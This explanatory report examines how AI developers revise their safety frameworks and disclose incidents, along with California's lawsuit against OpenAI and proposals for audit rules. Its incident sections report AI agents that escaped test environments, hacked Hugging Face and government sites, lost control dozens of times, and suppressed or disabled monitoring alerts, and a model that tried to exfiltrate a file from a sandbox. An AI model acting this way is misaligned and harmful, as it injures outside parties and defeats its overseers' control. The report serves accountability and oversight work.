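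Anthropic was open about the most important change, the loss of the unilateral pause. According to Zhu, it never mentioned some smaller ones, such as dropping a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to record differences between versions in its changelog, but the entry for that version only describes it as a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to an explanation. Anthropic has published redlines for five other revisions but not for this one. A redline of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, but Anthropic could have published a readable list of the 86 changes.

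### DeepMind's missing number

DeepMind made a much shorter change to its framework's threshold for models that speed up AI research. In version 2.0, a model crossed the threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, the model must have "been used" to do this, and the comparison is with "historical rates".

If DeepMind's models doubled the rate of AI progress compared with 2020–2024, an auditor would have a strong case under version 2.0 that the threshold had been crossed. Under version 3.0, DeepMind could reply that a doubling isn't substantial, or that progress in 2025 was already so fast that the increase is small.

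The loss of "can" may matter more than the loss of the number, which Zhu emphasises. The "2x" was only an example, but "can" made the threshold work as a warning, because a model able to double the pace of research would have crossed it before anyone used the model that way. Under the new wording, a model crosses the threshold only after the acceleration has happened.

DeepMind said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions, so Zhu counted the change as partially announced. DeepMind may have had a good reason for the change, since the pace of AI progress is difficult to measure and a false number can be worse than none. But Anthropic kept a number in version 3.0, where a similar threshold is met if a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one.

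### Separate documents for legal duties

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan (1)* (2025). The company said that the framework would address SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what it considered best practice.

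Separating the voluntary policy from the compliance framework could let a developer keep its ambitious promises where no regulator can enforce them. In the same announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers can't quietly abandon their commitments. Two months later, it removed the promise to pause from its voluntary policy. It did so openly, but the law presumably requires developers to comply only with the compliance framework, so the change carried less legal risk than it would have in a single document.

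Zhu found that Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits from the voluntary policy to the compliance framework, which suggests that it isn't simply moving promises out of the law's reach. But the commitments became less detailed. Version 2.2 of the policy called for independent validation of risk assessments, sampling of security controls and tests by renowned experts, while the compliance framework says that controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". The new promise may be easier for California to enforce in principle, but it will be harder for an auditor to test.

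A change to Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy can also lead to a change in its legal compliance framework. According to the framework's changelog, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in July 2026 to match an update to the policy. Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts from its website, so readers can't check whether this revision made the rule stricter or looser.

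There is even less evidence that OpenAI is splitting its promises this way. It published its Frontier Governance Framework thirteen months after the second version of its Preparedness Framework, so the new document can't explain how OpenAI loosened the older one. The new framework is also broader in at least one respect, because it covers smaller disasters, as SB 53 requires. The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI began after the Hugging Face attack will be a better test. If OpenAI drops promises in that rewrite without including them in the Frontier Governance Framework, the suspicion will be much stronger.

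A developer could avoid the problem by keeping one document and labelling its parts. METR has published a framework text with a key showing which provisions come from the EU Code, which from SB 53 and which from neither. Readers could then see whether a change affected a legal duty.

### Why developers loosen their rules

Developers may loosen their rules because they fear being held to them. Microsoft had voluntarily promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, the legal minimum, saying this aligned the schedule with "regulatory obligations". xAI dropped its limit on dishonesty after a public dispute over it and six months after SB 53 took effect. Zhu found no published explanation for the revision. If the law covers xAI as a large developer and the changes were material, xAI was required to publish an explanation.

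Developers were weakening their commitments well before SB 53 applied. Weakenings made up 78% of traced changes in revisions completed before 2026 and 72% in later ones, which suggests that the law did not start the trend. Fear of enforcement or public criticism could still be a cause, because developers may have seen the law coming and watchdogs could already embarrass them.

Competition better explains the largest changes, especially the exceptions tied to rivals, and Anthropic gives it as a reason. It explains less about Microsoft's review schedule, because a discussion twice a year would hardly delay a product.

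Developers may also have learned that their early rules were badly made. In 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold safety buffer it had been unable to measure, and it is sensible to replace a rule that nobody can follow. But learning should sometimes make rules stricter, and most changes to existing commitments loosened them. That would make sense if the first frameworks were too ambitious, as Anthropic now says of its own. Learning doesn't explain silence about a change, since a company that had found a flaw in its rule could say so.

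All three motives could have influenced the same revision, and the published texts aren't enough to tell which did. Internal drafts might be, particularly if they showed whether a safety researcher, a lawyer or someone worried about a launch date requested the change.

To explain why changelogs leave out some changes, Zhu compares two ideas from sociology. Diane Vaughan studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger and described "structural secrecy", in which specialisation prevents any part of an organisation from seeing all of its own deviations. People writing a changelog may similarly describe the changes they had in mind and miss the rest. This would explain gaps, but not why weakenings would be missing more often than strengthenings.

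John Meyer and Brian Rowan described "decoupling", in which an organisation shows outsiders a formal structure that differs from what it does. Such an organisation would have reason to advertise new safeguards and say less about those it had loosened. Zhu concludes that the large share of partially announced changes fits structural secrecy, while the difference between how new and loosened safeguards were announced fits decoupling.

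The case for decoupling is fairly weak. The difference in direction is clear only on the strict reading, which depends on the distinction that Zhu's coders found hardest to draw. The study also compares frameworks with changelogs, whereas Meyer and Rowan's theory is about the gap between documents and conduct. Zhu also allows for an innocent explanation, which is that the people who write changelogs are often the ones who championed the new safeguards and want to talk about them.

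### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change to a commitment, state its direction and let readers check it against the text. California's SB 53 requires a justification, and the EU Code requires a changelog saying how and why the framework changed. A developer could satisfy either with a line such as "we made our safeguard requirements less prescriptive", but readers would learn almost nothing about which safeguards it dropped. Zhu found no sign that the California duty had reduced silence. The strict rate of silence was 60% in revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% afterwards, though the comparison covers only eight revisions.

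A list of changes to the framework would help auditors as well as readers. An auditor who works only from the current version will treat every unannounced change as if it had always been the rule. If a developer replaced "will test" with "may test" in March, an auditor who arrived in December would find full compliance and might never learn that the test used to be compulsory.

Software can compare two versions of a framework only if both are public, which isn't true of Anthropic's compliance framework, and it doesn't explain which edits matter. Zhu acknowledges that redlines don't explain this either, and that a developer could bury an important change among hundreds of trivial ones. A separate list of important changes would solve this, but the developer would decide what to put on it. It might call a weakening a clarification, as OpenAI's critics could say of its note on GPT-5.3-Codex.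 Zhu's coders often disagreed about what counts as announced, so regulators should expect honest disputes too.

Listing the changes should take little work. The list for Meta's revision, which made 81 material changes, would need a few pages, and Meta's staff presumably discussed many of those changes before making them. A more serious concern is that developers might keep outdated rules to avoid the bad publicity of listing each weakening. Anthropic's safety buffer is the kind of rule that should be removed. Developers could reduce the bad publicity by giving a reason beside each change, although some readers would still count the weakenings and ignore the reasons.

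The duty to list changes would also not address commitments that were vague from the start. A developer that promises only "appropriate" testing can test less each year without changing the wording, so it would have no changes to list.

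## How AI developers have disclosed incidents and breaches

A developer commits a breach when it breaks a promise in its safety framework, even if no harm results, as when Anthropic finished an evaluation three days late in 2024. An incident, such as a model attacking an outside company, can happen even when the developer has followed all its own rules. Developers have been much more forthcoming about incidents than about breaches, which they rarely admit. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged that their AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

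### Breaches that developers reported themselves

Anthropic's 2024 list of where it fell short of its own policy is still the clearest example of a developer disclosing its own breaches. No penalty followed, but the company had little to lose, because it judged that the shortfalls posed minimal risk and no statute penalised them. The list is decent evidence that a developer will volunteer small lapses when disclosure carries little risk, but much weaker evidence that one would admit to skipping a biological weapons test now that SB 53 is in force.

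Comparable lists from other developers are hard to find. Outsiders raised most of the alleged breaches at OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the companies usually replied that the rule did not apply. A developer that reads its framework this way has no breach to report, and its staff may sincerely believe there was none. A count of self-reported breaches will therefore miss any case where the developer thinks its critics misread the rule.

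Developers sometimes admit to poor practice without admitting to a breach. NPR reports that OpenAI acknowledged, after the Hugging Face attack, that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. This failure was a breach only if OpenAI's framework required that monitoring for those models. OpenAI and its critics had disagreed since February about when the framework required misalignment safeguards, so the company could admit the failure and still deny that it had broken a rule.

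### When the 2026 incidents came to light

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When the public learned of it | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations during tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites | June | After the Hugging Face attack, according to California | By 16 November | OpenAI or third parties |
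| OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's agents interacted unexpectedly with two US government agencies' websites | Summer | During a later review | Late September | OpenAI |

The dates for the Hugging Face attack come mainly from OpenAI's own technical report of August 2026, and the date of OpenAI's announcement comes from the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A week after the attack ended, and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. It told the public a day later. Based on these dates, almost all of the delay in OpenAI's disclosure came from its failure to notice what its agents were doing.

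Stricter reporting deadlines would have made little difference, because OpenAI announced the attack the day after it discovered its involvement. California's deadline may not have applied, because the state defines reportable incidents narrowly.

However, California disputes whether OpenAI was unaware, alleging that the company "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped the test environment. If staff never saw those signs, OpenAI needs better monitoring. If they saw them and carried on, OpenAI arguably learned of the problem earlier than it says, and a deadline based on reasonable belief, like Illinois's, might have started sooner. Dated alerts and staff messages could show which happened, but the public hasn't seen them.

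Anthropic took longer to disclose its cases. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the breaches happened during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, so the earliest may have gone undisclosed for more than three months. Anthropic announced the breaches nine days after OpenAI disclosed its Hugging Face case. OpenAI's case may have prompted Anthropic to search its old test records, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, according to Reuters's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

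The Australian case also came to light after a delay. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California dates the access to June, before the Hugging Face attack. According to The Vanguard, the state says OpenAI and third parties have identified similar attacks since July, including some on government databases that hold sensitive health information. If so, investigators found older incidents because a more conspicuous one prompted them to look.

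Competitors can also expose incidents. In October, The Vanguard reports, the AI developer Cohere said that Alibaba's model Qwen3.8 had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test. Rivals have a commercial reason to publicise such behaviour rather than hide it, so their claims need checking. They can test only models they can obtain, so they couldn't have found the problems with OpenAI's unreleased models this way.

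### What OpenAI chose to disclose

By the end of September, OpenAI had disclosed other incidents besides the Hugging Face attack. Its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. OpenAI found this during a review of its models' unanticipated behaviour. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had notified affected organisations and published its findings.

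OpenAI has also created a framework for identifying when agents act in ways that don't match its instructions or goals, Pusateri told the Associated Press. This test is much broader than the legal definition of a critical safety incident. An agent that enters a forbidden website would meet the test even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI could learn from near misses that California doesn't require it to report.

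Once OpenAI identifies an incident, it must decide whether to publish it. California says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. OpenAI may have left out trivial cases or grouped several together in its public accounts, or it may have withheld embarrassing ones. A list of the cases, with a date and a sentence about each, would largely show which of these happened.

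The number is also easy to misread. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI reported the cases itself and that nobody has confirmed them as 80 separate cyberattacks. Attorney General Rob Bonta still called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. A developer that counts every small loss of control will look worse than one that counts only successful attacks. To compare developers fairly, a regulator would have to give them all the same definition of an incident.

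### California's investigation

Other states acted against OpenAI before California did. In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). They told OpenAI to preserve its records and protect employees who reported harmful or unlawful conduct. They also wanted it to stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack until it could show the testing was safe. California did not sign the letter. The Alabama Attorney General (2026), one of the signatories, announced a subpoena on 24 August.

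OpenAI published its technical report two days after the subpoena, but probably not because of it. OpenAI had promised such a report in July, and two days is very little time to produce one. The states' pressure could still have affected how much detail OpenAI included.

California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. That month he also said that his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, as Grande (2026) reported the next day in *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. Bonta described the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into incidents and risks involving OpenAI's models, so the investigation already went beyond Hugging Face. Pusateri responded that OpenAI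 looked forward to providing information.

California sued 47 days after serving the subpoena. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unnamed parties whom the state may identify later. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

### The two claims

The first claim in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs of escape. It also accuses OpenAI of deliberately removing safeguards from models during experiments and training, although the company applies them to models it releases.

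OpenAI has a reasonable answer to part of the state's criticism. A developer sometimes has to remove a model's safeguards to measure how dangerous it would be without them, since testers learn little about the hacking ability of a model that refuses every hacking request. But testing a model without safeguards requires a more secure environment, and the state's strongest point is that OpenAI's environment was weak when its models were most dangerous.

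The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. This claim suits the Hugging Face attack because it doesn't require the victim to have bought anything from OpenAI or relied on its promises. California also argues in the Attorney General's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

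The complaint's title page cites two statutes, neither of which is SB 53. The state could still rely on SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, including violations of other laws. But the allegations in the opening paragraphs concern OpenAI's public assurances and the danger of its tests, and California could prove both without showing that OpenAI broke its published framework. A victory for the state therefore might not settle whether OpenAI complied with the Preparedness Framework or the Frontier Governance Framework.

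California may have had practical reasons to rely on older laws. To prove a breach of the framework, it would have to establish which document applied and what its disputed clauses meant, whereas to prove deception it can compare a public assurance with what happened. The older laws also allow a wider range of remedies. California is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay civil penalties.

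The civil penalties could be small or enormous, depending on how the court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control and held both named defendants responsible for each, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted a misleading statement once for each of a million users, again for both defendants, the total would be $5 billion. At the lower figure, OpenAI would probably care much more about the court-ordered changes, especially if they restricted how it could train and test its models.

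### How OpenAI's disclosures became evidence

In its complaint, California relies on several things that OpenAI disclosed about itself. For example, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. This could help OpenAI show that it didn't knowingly let the attack continue, but the state cites it as evidence of "alarming gaps" in OpenAI's monitoring. Admitting that it knew about the attack would have hurt OpenAI even more.

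Bonta also cited two disclosures that OpenAI made after the state's investigation began, according to the Associated Press. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later, it published research finding that AI models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Bonta also noted that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, CBS News reports.

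The old warnings help the state by suggesting that OpenAI could have foreseen an attack. The October report suggests that OpenAI's monitoring still had weaknesses, which matters because California wants the court to order changes and not just punish past conduct. Reports of unsolved problems are therefore especially useful to a prosecutor, as well as to other developers who may have the same weakness and not know it.

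The research on supervision is the most troubling example. It would help any company that monitors AI agents, but OpenAI had less need to publish it than to tell Hugging Face what had happened. If developers' lawyers now review such research for what it might reveal in court, the public could lose findings that no reporting law requires developers to publish.

But the state did not need OpenAI's voluntary disclosures to learn of the attack, because Hugging Face had already made it public. Silence would also have carried a legal risk. Bonta wrote that the true extent of OpenAI's violations was unknown because of its "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". A lawyer might therefore advise another developer to stop making confident claims about its oversight, because those claims make an awkward disclosure look like proof of deception.

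### The charge of obstruction and OpenAI's reply

California accuses OpenAI of obstructing its inquiries. According to the complaint, as quoted by CyberScoop, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted communications. The attorney general's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the 80 losses of control. The Los Angeles Times reports that the office believes the known attacks may be only part of the problem.

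California also alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. The public can't yet judge this, though two of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October have made related claims. Bonta's office has repeatedly invited anyone with information to come forward, so employees who don't trust the company's own channels have another way to report a problem.

Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major developer has identified. He said the company had worked extensively and transparently to understand the problem, had published detailed technical and independent reports, and would continue to engage constructively with the attorney general's office.

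OpenAI's claim that it was transparent and the state's claim that it was obstructive could both be partly true. A company can publish a long technical report about one attack and still refuse to hand over internal messages about 79 other losses of control. Public reports are a poor substitute for those messages because the company chooses what to include and how to describe it. OpenAI wasn't completely uncooperative, since it told the state about the 80 cases. It may also have had legitimate reasons to redact some material, such as details that would help someone attack its systems. Seven weeks is a short time to answer detailed questions about dozens of incidents, but it is long enough to provide a basic list.

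OpenAI is right that other developers have had similar incidents, and California has not sued them. But Bonta had said he was examining Anthropic too, and OpenAI's case differs in ways that could explain the suit. About 700 of its agents allegedly took part in an attack that lasted two and a half days, and the victim noticed before OpenAI did. It isn't clear whether Anthropic or Meta has lost control of its agents as often as OpenAI, because the public accounts of the suit don't give figures for either company.

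The charge that California singled out OpenAI matters for how candid other developers are, even if it is no defence in court. They will want to know why California sued OpenAI and not a competitor. If they think the reason was the severity of the attack or poor cooperation, they have a reason to contain their agents and answer subpoenas. They have a reason to publish less if they think OpenAI was sued because it published so much. If OpenAI's disclosures counted in its favour, California could reduce that risk by explaining how.

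### Whether legal pressure has made developers quieter

The timing of the 2026 incidents suggests that the threat of lawsuits doesn't fully explain the silence. Anthropic's earliest intrusions and the Australian case both happened before any state had begun to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and neither became public promptly. Developers may have feared bad publicity or not known what their models had done. OpenAI also published bad news after the investigations began. It reported the problem with its monitoring in October, when it already had California's subpoena, and published the research on supervision in November.

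Legal pressure seems to have led to at least one disclosure. OpenAI gave the attorney general a higher count of lost-control cases than it had given the public, and the state's lawsuit then revealed the higher count. OpenAI might have published it eventually, but it hadn't done so when the state sued.

The same episode could discourage private admissions. In the model of confidential reporting, even a small chance that a report will become public can leave a developer better off hiding a breach than reporting it. Information that OpenAI gave the state appeared in a public lawsuit within months. OpenAI provided it during an investigation, so its disclosure didn't break a promise of confidentiality under SB 53. Still, that distinction may not reassure another company's lawyers when they decide how much to tell a regulator.

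OpenAI's behaviour up to November is also a poor guide to how developers will behave now. Until then, nobody knew how California would use the disclosures. OpenAI was already facing lawsuits from at least eight states over harm that ChatGPT had allegedly caused its users, so its lawyers had other reasons to be cautious. If its reports become vaguer in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the cause was the California case, those lawsuits or a change in its models.

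No published study appears to measure whether checking AI developers against their frameworks changes what they report. Such a study would need evidence of breaches and incidents that developers hadn't reported. Researchers could sample original test logs and compare the date of each failure with the dates when staff first noticed it and when the company reported it. They could do this before and after the Illinois audits begin in 2028. With only a few developers to compare, they would probably learn more from changes in those delays than from the number of reports.

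## Audit rules designed to keep problems visible

A developer that finds a breach has to weigh what it would lose by reporting it against what it risks by keeping quiet. Lawmakers can change both, but the AI laws passed so far do so only in part.

### A smaller fine for confessing, a larger one for hiding

The simplest way to encourage developers to report their own breaches is to reduce the fine for those that report promptly and increase it for those that hide a breach.

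California and Illinois offer no such discount. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bases the penalty on "the severity of the violation", and Illinois's law uses the same words. A court might impose a smaller penalty on a developer that admitted a violation, but the developer couldn't count on it.

Both states penalise one kind of cover-up. A developer that skips a promised test and then announces that it ran the test commits two violations, so the maximum penalty in California rises from $1 million to $2 million. In Illinois it could rise to $4 million if the court treated the false announcement as a subsequent violation. Saying nothing about the skipped test may add no penalty.

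A federal bill introduced by Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner in September 2026 would impose penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. At that rate, the penalty for one violation would reach California's maximum in four days and could reach about $91 million after a year. If the daily penalty stopped when the developer reported the breach, the developer would save money by reporting sooner.

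The European Commission may reduce a developer's fine if the developer has implemented commitments under the Code of Practice (European Commission, 2025). It also expects developers of the riskiest models to report to it proactively, but its guidelines include no promise of a smaller fine for reporting a breach.

Discounts could let a careless developer break its rules, confess and pay little. A state can limit this by denying discounts for repeated violations and serious harm, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does. The harder problem is that fines are only a small part of what a developer stands to lose. In the worked example, waiving a $1 million fine gives a company little reason to confess if it fears losing $50 million in business and lawsuits. Most of the incentive to report would therefore have to come from the surcharge for concealment.

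### Telling the regulator but not the public

Confidential reporting reduces those larger losses. SB 53 exempts three kinds of document from California's public-records law: reports of critical safety incidents, assessments of risk from internal model use, and reports from certain employees. The Illinois General Assembly exempted the same three, along with unredacted audit reports and any of the auditor's working papers that the state receives.

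From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for employees' reports. Illinois must produce its first summary of incidents by January 2029. These summaries may contain little, because the legal definition of an incident is so narrow that California's first one might not include the Hugging Face attack.

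The exemptions have two gaps. First, they stop journalists and competitors from requesting the state's files, but neither law stops the attorney general from using a report in a lawsuit. Officials can also pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. Second, the exemptions mainly cover reports that developers must file anyway. If a developer volunteered that it had skipped a test and no incident had followed, SB 53 would not clearly exempt that report from disclosure, although another exemption might.

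Confidentiality can also leave people exposed to a danger that the government knows about. A company in Hugging Face's position needs to know about an attack within hours, even if the disclosure hurts the developer's reputation. A better rule would require the developer to warn anyone affected immediately, but let it report its internal failures confidentially. The regulator would then publish the technical cause after the repair, though the public might want it sooner.

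### Separating learning from enforcement

Developers would have less reason to fear reporting if the office that studied their mistakes could not punish them, as in aviation's reporting system. California partly separates the two roles. Developers send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, and only the attorney general can sue for penalties. But SB 53 also mentions the attorney general passing on those reports, so the attorney general is evidently meant to see them. In Illinois, developers must send each report to the emergency agency and the attorney general at the same time. The EU's AI Office encourages developers to cooperate informally while they train their models, but it also investigates them when the Commission is considering a fine.

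California could separate reporting from enforcement more fully by creating an office that accepts reports of breaches and near misses as well as legally defined incidents. The office would publish lessons from the reports and identify a developer to the attorney general only in cases of crime, serious harm or imminent danger. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* report, SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, and California still needs to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Reports would be poor evidence for that policy if lawyers had removed the details.

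Under this arrangement, one office could know about a dangerous breach while another declined to investigate for lack of evidence, which would look terrible. To reduce that risk, the law could protect only the report and leave the underlying logs and messages open to investigation. The attorney general could then bring a case based on evidence found independently, as the Federal Aviation Administration can against a pilot who has reported to NASA. Developers would still have some reason to worry about reporting, since only immunity would fully reassure them.

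### Europe's lenient first year

Regulators can also start gently and increase the pressure on companies that don't respond. The EU did this with developers that signed its Code of Practice. In a set of questions and answers, the European Commission said that in the first year from August 2025, the AI Office would not consider signatories to have broken their commitments if they did not implement all of them immediately. The Commission's *General FAQ* is more cautious, and therefore safer to rely on. It says the Office will "not necessarily" consider them to have broken their commitments, and will treat them as acting in good faith.

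The Commission gave up little by being this lenient, because it couldn't fine anyone until 2 August 2026. Its leniency gave developers a reason to be open about what they hadn't finished. In its guidelines, the Commission asked developers who expected difficulties to tell the Office how and when they would comply, so a developer could admit that its cybersecurity was behind schedule and get help instead of being accused of non-compliance.

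The Office soon began sending formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first to 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

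Critics worry that the initial leniency will become permanent. Before the new powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups wrote to the Commission that "the credibility of the entire regime depends on penalties being used in appropriate circumstances". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, said in an interview that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A Commission official said the Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue".

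These positions are closer than they seem. American factories were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced enforcement, so constructive dialogue probably works better when the company expects a fine if the dialogue fails. The EU's grace period at least had a fixed end. The Office could make its next steps equally predictable by publishing how long a developer has to fix a problem before it opens a formal investigation.

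### Legal protection for audited developers

A safe harbour can give a developer a reason to invite outside scrutiny. An early version of California's SB 813 contained one, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Courts would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model. An injured person could still have won, but only by overcoming that presumption.

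The version of SB 813 that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 does not include the safe harbour. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), audits are voluntary. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A developer might still want an audit to show the court, but it can't be sure how much the audit will help.

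SB 813 may improve the quality of auditors more. By January 2028 a state agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them over conflicts of interest or material misrepresentations in their audit reports. Newsom also signed AB 1405, according to CIO Dive, so California will have a registry of AI auditors it can use if it decides to assign auditors.

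California had good reason to be wary of the original safe harbour, because a developer could have picked the most lenient certifier and then used the certificate as a defence against people its model had injured. If legislators try again, they could withdraw the protection from any developer that hid a known breach from its auditor. The developer would then gain more from disclosing the breach than from finding a lenient certifier.

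Brundage and colleagues propose a different kind of safe harbour, for auditors and safety researchers. It would protect good-faith work that follows established best practices, while avoiding gaps in liability. This seems easier to defend because it encourages people to look for faults without excusing the developer that caused them.

### Auditing how a developer finds its own faults

A standard compliance audit checks whether the developer broke a rule. If any breach counts against it, the developer has a reason to record less. An auditor could also check whether the developer finds its own breaches, records them and fixes their causes. A developer with 30 well-documented breaches might then receive a better report than one that claims to have none but has never looked for them.

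The law already allows this. In Illinois, the auditor must assess internal controls as well as compliance. In Europe, the Code requires developers to make people responsible for overseeing and checking risk management, give them enough resources and promote a healthy risk culture. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) turns the duty to assign responsibilities into a detailed checklist. An auditor should go beyond a checklist like this, because a company can appoint a head of risk assurance who never finds any problems.

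Four tests would show more.

| Test | What the auditor does | Sign of trouble | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the records | Searches original logs for breaches, then checks how many are in the developer's own breach log | Many are missing | Fill the log with trivial breaches |
| Plant a fault | Secretly introduces a harmless error, such as a missing approval on a dummy model, and times the response | Nobody notices, or somebody notices and doesn't report it | Warn staff that a test is coming |
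| Follow the repair | Takes a sample of past breaches and checks whether the cause has gone | The same failure returns, or the developer only relaxed the rule | Blame each breach on a different "human error" |
| Follow the bad news | Traces concerns that staff raised to see who heard them and what happened | Concerns stop at middle management | Steer staff towards unrecorded conversations |

The first test can also give a rough estimate of how many breaches nobody has found. Suppose the developer has logged 30 breaches. The auditor searches independently and finds 20, of which 15 are in the log, so the developer caught 75% of the breaches the auditor found. If it caught the same share of all its breaches, the total is about 30 × 20 / 15, or 40, and neither the developer nor the auditor has found about five of them.

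These numbers are rough estimates. With only 20 breaches to go on, the developer's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%. The real total is also probably above 40, because some breaches, such as those that leave no record, are hard for anyone to find. The estimate is most useful for comparing one year with the next, if the auditor searches the same way each time.

A developer could do well on this check by recording every late form but leaving out the two skipped tests that mattered. The auditor should therefore calculate the rate separately for serious breaches. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors define their own criteria instead of accepting the company's. Only one or two directors should know about the planted fault in advance. A list of every change to the framework would help the auditor notice if the "repair" was a change to the rule.

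An audit of how a developer handles breaches can't replace an audit of whether it followed its framework. A developer that skipped a biological weapons test, recorded the omission neatly and then improved its procedures has still released a model without knowing how dangerous it was. The auditor should report both the breach and how the developer handled it, so that good records don't hide how serious the breach was.

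### Protecting staff who speak up

Under all of these remedies, a developer can still hide a breach that nobody outside can find. Employees are then the main check, because they may know about a breach that left no trace in the logs.

| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | What happens if the developer retaliates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The employee can sue and may recover legal fees |
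| Illinois SB 315 | The same group | The same dangers, or a violation of the Illinois act | The act lists no penalty and creates no right to sue |
| New York | Employees, under existing state law | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Existing state law applies |

California and Illinois both preserve other employees' rights under older whistleblower laws, including the right to report violations of the new acts. Ganz and Koch therefore conclude in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that every employee in California can safely report a violation of SB 53, but only the safety staff can safely report a catastrophic risk that breaks no rule. Because breaching a framework violates SB 53, an ordinary engineer who reports a skipped test should have some protection.

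SB 53 covers an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that there is a substantial danger, even if no harm has occurred yet. The San Francisco Public Press reports that the law generally protects employees only after harm has occurred, but the enacted text doesn't support this. The newspaper's criticisms of whom the law leaves out are stronger. Early drafts covered contractors, board members and corporate officers, but legislators removed them in September 2025. Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry.

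Extending SB 53's protections to contractors would not expose many trade secrets, because the law protects disclosures to officials and certain people inside the company, not to newspapers, and keeps employees' reports out of public records. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version as a way to protect trade secrets and prevent unfair accusations.

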